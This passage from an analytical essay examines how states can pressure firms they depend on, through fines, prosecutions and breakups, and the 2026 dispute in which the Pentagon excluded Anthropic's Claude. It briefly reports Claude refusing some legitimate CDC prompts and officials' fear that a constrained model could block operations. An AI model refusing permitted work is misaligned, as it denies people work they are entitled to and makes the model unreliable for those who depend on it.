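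The episode does not prove that a government will back down when it depends on a firm. Reuters and the Journal both reported the review, but the conclusion that most contracts were too important to cut comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, and the other accounts repeat it. Officials who wanted to end an embarrassing quarrel had a reason to present the retreat as a matter of national security. The quarrel had also cooled. Musk said on 11 June that some of his posts had gone too far, and although the two men clashed again in early July, Trump wrote on 24 July that he wanted Musk's companies to thrive.

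The law may also have discouraged Trump. Criticising a president is not a ground for excluding a firm from government contracts. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, but it has to pay the contractor's settlement costs, and a court might object if the motive was revenge. Reuters could not establish whether cancelling the contracts would be legal or practical.

Still, the scorecards suggest that officials thought the decision should depend partly on whether competitors existed. The reported plan for the missile defence system also fits this, since the government did not yet rely on SpaceX for it and could more easily give the work to someone else.

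### Fines

A fine leaves the service running, so the state faces no stoppage and has nothing to migrate. In the credibility condition, the state's loss from carrying out the threat is therefore close to zero, and it can credibly threaten a fine even if it could not function for a week without the firm. The difficulty is making the fine large enough to influence the firm.

The European Union has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under its AI Act since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces the rules, can also evaluate models and restrict their sale.

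For a company the size of Anthropic, with about $50 billion of revenue expected in 2026, the 3 per cent limit is about $1.5 billion. Anthropic took in that much about every eight days in the third quarter. The law bases the limit on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue doubles every year would pay at most 1.5 per cent of its current revenue.

A fine does not deter a firm that does better by paying it and carrying on. Suppose a firm with $50 billion of turnover can earn $1 billion by breaking a rule, and the regulator has an even chance of catching it and imposing the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The expected fine is $750 million, so the firm still expects to gain $250 million by breaking the rule. The fine would deter the firm only if the chance were at least two in three, or if the regulator could also take away the profit or order the firm to stop.

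Small fines can even make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents a small sum for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about a service they were now paying for. Companies calculate the cost of a fine more carefully than parents do, but a compliance department may still come to treat a routine fine as permission to break the rule.

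The state may end up paying part of the fine itself. In the earlier bargaining example, the firm had $3 billion to lose by leaving and won a price increase of $6 billion. If the firm expects that staying will bring $1 billion in fines, it has only $2 billion to lose by leaving, and the increase grows to $6.5 billion. The state collects $1 billion in fines and pays half of it back through the higher price. This does not apply to a fine that the firm would owe whether or not it kept the contract.

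A fine large enough to threaten the firm with bankruptcy would also expose the state to the same stoppage as a ban, and the state might have to rescue the company it had just fined. A firm that earns most of its money from customers other than the government can pay a much larger fine before that happens. If a firm refuses to pay, courts can usually take money from its bank accounts without interfering with its computers. If a foreign firm has few local assets, a regulator might have to restrict the model's sale instead, which is another form of exclusion and would also hurt local businesses that use the model.

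Fines can also provoke political retaliation. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. Europe would still have had access to Google's search engine, but it would have had to weigh the damage tariffs would do to its exports.

### Prosecuting a very large firm

A prosecutor who charges an operating firm may put its government contracts at risk as well as expose it to a fine. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an indictment for fraud is enough to suspend a contractor, and a conviction is a ground for debarment.

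Much of American prosecutors' caution about charging large firms comes from the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In March 2002 the Justice Department announced that Andersen had been indicted for destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Andersen from new federal contracts the next day. Clients had already begun to leave, and now they left in large numbers. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, gave up auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then very little of the firm remained.

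Andersen's rivals took over its audits, so the stoppage prosecutors might have feared did not happen. But only four very large accounting firms remained. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors made it pay $456 million and agreed to drop the charge if it met their terms. As with Boeing, punishing one supplier had made it harder to punish the next, because convicting KPMG might have left only three firms.

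HSBC received similar treatment in December 2012. The bank admitted failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, which let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers move at least $881 million through it. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and drop them after five years if the bank complied. Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said HSBC would almost certainly have lost its American banking licence if the department had prosecuted it.

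The following March the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute" very large banks when a prosecution might damage the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to jail. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior Justice Department officials had rejected their own specialists' recommendation to prosecute HSBC, and that British officials had warned US officials about the consequences for financial stability.

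Critics think prosecutors drew the wrong lesson from Andersen. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found no public company convicted between 2001 and 2010 that was destroyed by its conviction. Andersen was unusually fragile because an auditor depends on its reputation and cannot audit public companies once convicted. But Markoff may have found no such cases partly because prosecutors offered the companies most likely to collapse deals to avoid conviction.

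The case of the French bank BNP Paribas is better evidence that a state can convict a firm it cannot safely close. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid almost $9 billion, but regulators let it keep its licences. New York's regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing certain dollar payments for a year. The ban began six months after the settlement, which gave customers time to make other arrangements. Prosecutors could do something similar with an operating firm if the agencies that used it agreed beforehand to keep their contracts.

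Prosecutors could also charge the responsible managers instead of the firm, which would keep running a benefits system while its chief executive was on trial. But they would have to prove what each person knew and did, which is hard in a large company. They charged no HSBC executive over the drug money laundered through the bank.

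## The United States government against Anthropic in 2026

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026, a war with Iran was beginning and Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced AI model on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon had no rival model in place to replace it, whereas the Air Force had been able to move seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed. The Pentagon still went ahead, and on 5 October it announced that it had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after the order to do so.

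### A dispute over two uses

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms of use let the military use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence, mount cyberattacks and collect some kinds of intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. Neither side disputed these facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

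The conditions existed only on paper, since Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had also tolerated them for some time. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for top-secret work while both prohibitions were in force.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military staff AI tools for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Hegseth required the Pentagon's wording in all the department's AI contracts, which left its negotiators little room to make an exception.

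Over three months of emails, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the company's case to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon can already collect social media posts and permits to carry concealed guns, and AI might let it use such records to target civilians, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

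The Pentagon objected to Anthropic deciding how the department could use Claude. An unnamed senior official argued that the two excepted categories had a large grey area, and that the department could neither negotiate each use nor risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon later said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei answered that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not affect operational decisions, Fortune (2026) reported.

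The worry about blocked tasks had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But winning the contract dispute would not have removed this risk, because a model refuses requests due to its training or the filters around it, and deleting two prohibitions from a contract would not change either of them.

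### Two threats that contradicted each other

In mid-February the senior official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including cutting Anthropic off, but that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". So the official who made the first public threat also admitted that carrying it out would take time.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude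 without the restrictions.

Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. The two threats also rested on opposite assumptions about whether the Pentagon depended on Claude. The threat to exclude Anthropic was credible if the Pentagon could manage without Claude. If it could not, that threat was a bluff, but the threat to force the company to keep working might not be. Whether or not Hegseth planned it this way, Anthropic's managers could not feel safe merely because they thought the Pentagon needed them.

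Anthropic still refused, and on 26 February Amodei wrote publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. A credible threat can fail because the deterrence condition, qL ≥ g, also depends on g, the target's gain from defiance. Anthropic's gain was mostly not financial, as it held that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Government sales were also a small part of its income.

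About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation shortly after the deadline and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The company received formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

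Scientific American likened the standoff to a game of chicken. Neither side backed down, but the Pentagon had given itself months to adjust to the break. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the classified networks. It accepted the Pentagon's terms at first, but after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced heavy criticism inside and outside the company, it hurriedly added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted. If Hegseth meant to pressure other suppliers into accepting every lawful use, he did not fully succeed with OpenAI, the first to step in.

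### Seven months to replace one model

Less than a week after Trump gave the order, CBS News reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model. The Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth had said, but none of them had a system ready to do Claude's work in the war.

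The Pentagon brought in replacements for Claude over the spring and summer. By 8 June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On the unclassified side, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

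On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The six-month deadline had passed on 27 August, so the Pentagon was already two weeks late. It finished the move 220 days after Trump's order, 39 days past the deadline. Michael's figure was a spoken estimate, and the last tenth may have included the systems that were hardest to move.

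Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven, the Palantir platform that US Transportation Command and others use. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources contradicted the official account. Different parts of the military may have switched at different times. The Marine Corps had ruled out Claude in Maven by 20 March, when one of its colonels spoke to Rozouvan and Barton for *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Only three days earlier, Stanley had said that the move away from Claude in the Iran operations would not begin for more than a month.

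Small defence companies reacted faster. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Their investor said they read the requirements very strictly because they depended on large defence contracts. Other start-ups saw an opportunity. By April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small makers of military AI, Stone (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

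### What the military lost

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok "way faster" than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the designation, so he had good reason to describe the replacements favourably. But his account is plausible, because the new models were more recent than those the military had been using in February, and AI was improving quickly.

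Another official at the same conference was less happy. This person paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an email inbox, run agents or let other programs call its models. Claude would also have been slow under the same restrictions, so the ban caused little of the difference. A third official was enthusiastic about the new tools and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

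None of these accounts compares the same task before and after the switch, and the financial cost of the migration is unknown. The evidence makes a catastrophic loss unlikely, because the military was fighting a war for part of this period and a major failure would have been hard to hide. A modest loss, such as slower analysis in some units for a few months, could easily have gone unreported.

Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. The leading company can change from month to month, he argued, and if that one model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been left with an inferior tool. The same reliance had weakened the Pentagon's threat to exclude Anthropic, although Michael did not mention that.

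### Why the exclusion was affordable

Claude kept running while the Pentagon prepared its replacements, so T, the time without the service, was probably close to zero rather than 220 days. In the worked example, a seven-month stoppage would cost the state 2 × 7 + 3 = $17 billion, more than its gain of $10 billion. With no stoppage, the state would pay only the $3 billion for migration, and the threat becomes credible.

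The government could bear the disruption of excluding Anthropic largely because the company promised an orderly exit. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and after the designation he said it was a priority that troops should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". A company trying to protect itself could instead have warned that its support would end on the day any designation took effect.

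Anthropic had reasons to do so besides principle. Cutting off the military during a war would have frightened other customers and strengthened the case for using the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's power to disrupt the work was also limited. The government first argued in court that the company had secret access to its models after installing them in national security systems. The government later dropped that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that no such access existed.

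Anthropic could withhold engineers and new versions of Claude Gov, but it could not switch off the model already installed on a classified network. In that respect Claude Gov was more like a tank than like the hosted services that most agencies rent. Installing the software this way gave the Pentagon some protection, perhaps without its having considered leverage at all.

The way the military used Claude also made it easier to replace. Palantir built the Maven platform, which includes the maps, data connections and apps. The language model is one component of that platform, so replacing it left the rest in place. The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic without reducing its dependence on Palantir.

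### One designation struck down, another upheld

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in separate suits. The suit in California, before Lin, covered the designation under a defence procurement statute, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The other suit, filed directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, covered the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

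Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead designated Anthropic under a rarely used statute. Ending the contracts would have required the same migration by the Pentagon. The designation mainly added to Anthropic's loss, with little extra burden on the government apart from the lawsuits.

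On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names the three judges as Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. The war had made Claude harder for the Pentagon to give up, but also made the judges more reluctant to interfere. Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

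Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, six months to the day after Trump's order. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but it cited "trust", arguing that a company so hostile in the press might tamper with its own models. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, and one message read "we are very close here". She concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them, which was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. The government had also denied Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it.

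A state obtains R, the deterrent value of punishment, by making an example of one firm. Lin's ruling limits how an American government may do this. Officials can stop buying from a company that refuses their terms, but they cannot punish it for public criticism to frighten others. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that her final order permanently blocked the challenged measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

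Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, thought the ruling paid too little attention to the military's problem. Thayer (2026) agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what its product will do.

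The D.C. Circuit took a similar view on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

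Katsas's concern is that a model can fail in a crisis because of how its maker trained it, even if the maker has no access to it and no wish to interfere. This is different from the concern that the government abandoned in California. Any company's model could fail this way, so the concern is a better argument for testing all models and keeping a second one ready than for excluding Anthropic in particular.

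Together, the rulings left in force only the part of the penalty that least affected Anthropic's income. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of military work, including work by contractors, but it could not forbid those contractors to use Claude in unrelated business or make the rest of the government drop it. Those wider measures had threatened Anthropic's commercial revenue, which is most of its income. Lin first blocked them with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, about a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has still cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

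The litigation was still under way in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Vincent reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If they are right, R has a drawback that the credibility condition omits, because it may lead some companies to refuse to sell to the military at all.

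Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

### The June recall and the demand for Mythos

While the Pentagon was still replacing Claude, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on 12 June that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. According to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Hegseth was not responsible for the order, but he responded to it by posting that each passing day proved he had been right to expel the company.

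It is unclear whether the order exempted government users. It may not have affected the military's classified systems, which ran the separate Claude Gov models that Anthropic could not reach. Private customers lost the new models for 19 days.

The order was closer to a product recall than to the Pentagon's designation, since the stated reason was a security flaw and not the company's terms. A recall also becomes harder to order as dependence grows. If a government paid its pensions through Mythos 5, withdrawing the model for 19 days could stop the payments. Officials might leave a dangerous flaw in place to avoid that, even if the firm had neither defied them nor asked for anything.

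Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's newest models while the designation stood. Lin wrote in August that officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a government that had expelled it would still want its best products. That belief weakens the threat of exclusion against any firm that expects to stay ahead of its rivals.

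### How far the case applies to deeper dependence

Being the only supplier in place did not protect Anthropic, even at the start of a war. A firm that is the sole operator of a government's benefit payments should not assume that this makes it safe, particularly if it has insulted the president. One source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight.

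The 220 days are more useful as a minimum. The Pentagon missed its deadline even though it had three capable rivals to choose from, a supplier that helped it leave, and staff who had worked with Claude for two years or less and could presumably still do much of the work without it. A tax office that had relied on one model for ten years, and had lost the staff who could check a new one, would probably need much longer. It also could not count on the old firm to keep the service running during the switch.

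The availability of rivals is the condition most likely to change. OpenAI was able to sign a deal within hours because its models were good enough for the same work. If Anthropic's model had been the only one that could do the job, the Pentagon would have had no replacement to install, and six months of notice would only have delayed the stoppage. Hegseth's other threat, to force the company to keep working, would then have mattered more than the threat to exclude it.

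The case also provides little evidence about a firm that has captured the state it serves. Anthropic became a visible opponent by openly refusing a demand and giving its reasons in the press. Any allies it had inside the Pentagon did not save it. A firm that agreed to every use while overcharging or misusing the records it held would give leaders less cause for anger. The officials who relied on it would have more reason to defend it and might never make the threat.

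The Pentagon can now threaten its suppliers more credibly than it could in February, because it uses several models and could drop one and move the work to another that its staff already know. Excluding Anthropic led to this arrangement, but the Pentagon could have set it up earlier, before it had a supplier to punish.

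## Breaking up the firm

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies had models good enough to replace it. A government with no such alternative might try to create one by breaking up the firm whose AI runs its operations.

An American court can normally break up a company only for violating antitrust law. The firm in the hypothetical case misused taxpayers' records, which would not be enough. Being the only supplier would not be enough either, because a company may lawfully win a monopoly by having the best product. Prosecutors would have to prove that the firm had shut out rivals unfairly, perhaps by making customers of its cloud service take its model too.

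### What a court could divide

An AI company that runs government work has a trained model, computers to run it on, a cloud service that connects customers to it, a unit that deals with the government, and researchers building the next model.

The model is the easiest part to divide because it is a file. A court could order a copy for each successor company, and on the first day both copies would assess a tax return the same way. Computers are harder to share because two successors can't use the same chip at the same time. If one successor got the tax contract but too few chips, its service would slow down or fail in the filing season. A court could prevent this by reserving computing capacity for the government.

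The engineers are the hardest part of the firm to divide. If forty of them know how to maintain the tax model, a court cannot assign all forty to both new companies, and some may resign rather than accept their assignment. A copy of the model would work for a while without them, but it would need updating as tax law changes each year and fraudsters learn its weaknesses.

The effect of a breakup on a government service depends on where the court splits the firm. Selling the firm's consumer app would not disturb a tax service, but the state would depend on the firm as much as before. Separating the cloud service from the model's developer would be safe if the cloud company had to keep hosting the model. The firm's government unit could become a separate company and keep the service running if it took a copy of the model, the maintenance engineers and enough computing power. It would still need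 new models from its former parent, or its own researchers to build them. Dividing the research team in half might not affect the current service, but it might leave neither half able to build the next model.

The split most useful to the state would create two complete companies, each able to run the service. In the worked example, a standby supplier made the threat of a ban credible. A breakup could provide that standby supplier, but only while both successors remained able to do the work.

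### How the Defense Department protected AT&T

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the largest firm the United States has broken up while its armed forces relied on it. AT&T's network carried about 80 per cent of the country's telecommunications, according to *Learning to Live with Divestiture*, a military paper on the aftermath of the breakup. The company controlled 22 local telephone companies and owned the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories.

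In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under antitrust law to make it give up Western Electric. Judge Harold Greene recounted the suit's history in his August 1982 opinion in a later case, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked the defence secretary to help get the suit suspended until the war ended. The attorney general refused.

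AT&T tried again under President Eisenhower. In July 1953 the new defence secretary, Charles Wilson, sent the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, a letter that AT&T had written for him. In it, Wilson argued that separating Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defence projects relied.

Under the settlement of 24 January 1956, AT&T kept all its businesses but agreed to stay out of unregulated industries and to license its patents. The military's reliance on AT&T was probably not the only reason it avoided a breakup. According to a memorandum by the company's general counsel, Attorney General Brownell had told him before Defense Secretary Wilson sent the letter that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

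### Why the breakup went ahead in 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, and the trial opened in January 1981. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling 1983), written by an army colonel who had managed military communications, describes how the Defense Department tried to stop the case. On 21 February 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general that control of the country's strategic weapons relied on AT&T's network. Weinberger then told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to drop the suit, and on 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, repeated the request in writing.

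William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied the next day that he did not "intend to fold up my tent and go away". His two superiors had stepped aside from the case because of their past ties to AT&T.

On 30 June the Defense Department completed a study predicting that a breakup would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect". The study argued that the military needed one company to plan the whole network and restore service in an emergency. Separate companies would have little reason to plan together, and no contract could fully make up for that.

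AT&T produced the study in court. That August, in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) found that its technical content came almost entirely from the company. The only person at the responsible defence agency who claimed to be able to check the material was a lawyer, and AT&T was the only private organisation to review the draft. The Defense Department relied on AT&T both to run the network and to predict what would happen if somebody else ran it. Greene admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

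The two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local companies but keep Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance network, and it would be free to enter the computer business. Its chairman, Charles Brown, later said in an interview held by Columbia Business School that he suspected a milder settlement "would not have lasted very long".

The settlement required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Defense Department complained in April that nobody had specified the contact point's staff, funding or authority. Greene agreed, and expected AT&T to specify them in its reorganisation plan. AT&T also had to give the local companies priority technical support until September 1987. Some critics wanted Greene to separate the local companies at once, but he refused because doing so could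 have disrupted the national network "for months or perhaps years".

The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984, 16 months after the final order. The local companies now belonged to seven regional groups, which jointly owned an organisation called Bellcore that served as the emergency contact. That month the government opened a coordinating centre where its staff worked alongside staff from the telephone companies.

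The military's reliance on AT&T had helped to delay a breakup in 1956, but it had less effect on the suit filed in 1974, partly because the military had become less dependent on the company. Witnesses with close ties to the Defense Department testified that it increasingly used its own networks and other suppliers. The settlement also let AT&T keep Western Electric, which Wilson had wanted to protect, and Bell Laboratories, which still supplied the military with sophisticated equipment. Finally, Weinberger could object to the suit but had no power to end it, and Baxter was unwilling to drop it.

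The military lost the single manager it had wanted to keep. Writing shortly before the breakup, Bolling expected higher costs and possibly slower repairs, although he also saw opportunities in a competitive market. The breakup separated local from long-distance service but left most people with only one local telephone company, now under a different owner.

### How long a breakup takes

The major American cases since 1949 have all taken years:

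| Case | Suit filed | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949 suit | January 1949 | Settlement without a breakup, January 1956 | 7 years |
| AT&T, 1974 suit | November 1974 | Breakup, January 1984 | 9 years 1 month |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Rules on conduct, November 2002 | 4 years 5 months |
| Google, search | October 2020 | No breakup, September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | No breakup, September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

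In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for its Windows operating system and one for its other software, but he suspended the order during the appeal. A year later the appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup, partly because Jackson had held no hearing on the evidence about remedies and had talked to reporters about the case. George W. Bush had become president by then, and his administration stopped asking for a breakup.

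In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and ruled that the Justice Department had "overreached", according to Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*. Google must instead share some search data with competitors. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that the two sides were still arguing about how to carry out the order more than a year later. Both have appealed, and they asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

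The other case concerned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but on 2 September 2026 she declined to make it sell its advertising exchange. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead let rival exchanges connect to its tools on equal terms for six years. The government had asked for 15 years, according to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (2026). Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* noted that American enforcers had failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. The third attempt was a suit against Meta, which owns Facebook.

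AI changes a great deal in the time an antitrust case takes. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the search suit against Google began, and when Judges Mehta and Brinkema chose remedies, both had to consider whether AI would weaken Google's position anyway. The military used Claude from 2024 to October 2026, a shorter period than the advertising case lasted. By the time a court split up an AI company, the model each successor received a copy of might be obsolete.

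Delay also makes misconduct more profitable. Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year by shutting out rivals, and its managers see a one-in-four chance of a breakup that would cost it $12 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion. If the case takes six years, the firm earns $6 billion in the meantime, so the threat does not deter it. The threat would work only if the case ended within three years.

Meanwhile the state may come to depend more on the firm. In the earlier example, the reversal cost was $5 billion after one year and grew by 25 per cent annually. If the state sued at that point and the case took as long as the Google advertising case, the cost would reach about $11 billion by the ruling, more than the $10 billion the state would gain from punishing the firm. This matters only if the breakup would disrupt the service as much as a ban would, but that risk also grows as agencies give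 the firm more work.

A firm can hope for a friendlier government too. Every case in the table lasted through at least one change of president.

### Whether a slow breakup is easier to believe

One advantage of this slowness is that the service keeps running during the trial and the transition, so a well-planned breakup may involve no stoppage at all. If so, T is zero in the credibility condition and the state pays only for the reorganisation. No single official has to order a shutdown either, because a prosecutor brings the case, a judge decides it and the company carries out the order. Baxter did not have to run military communications after the AT&T breakup, which probably made it easier for him to ignore Weinberger.

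This is a good argument when a judge can see how the service will continue. But judges can also refuse a breakup because they worry about disruption. Google argued that its advertising system handled 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* listed possible harm to small websites among the objections to a sale. It also reported concern that a sale would take three to five years, plus appeals, while rules on Google's conduct could start to take effect within a year. A judge asked to split the firm that pays a country's pensions would have far more reason to hesitate.

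Critics think Brinkema was too cautious. Montoya points out that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another, and that potential buyers had testified that they were interested, although they would not commit before examining the business. By contrast, the European Commission said that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). A firm that operates in several countries therefore can't assume that one favourable ruling has ended the threat of a breakup.

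Even a credible threat of a breakup may deter a firm less than the threat of a ban. In the AT&T breakup, shareholders received shares in the new regional companies, so they still owned the whole business in separate pieces. Executives are left running a smaller company after a breakup, but the owners may lose little.

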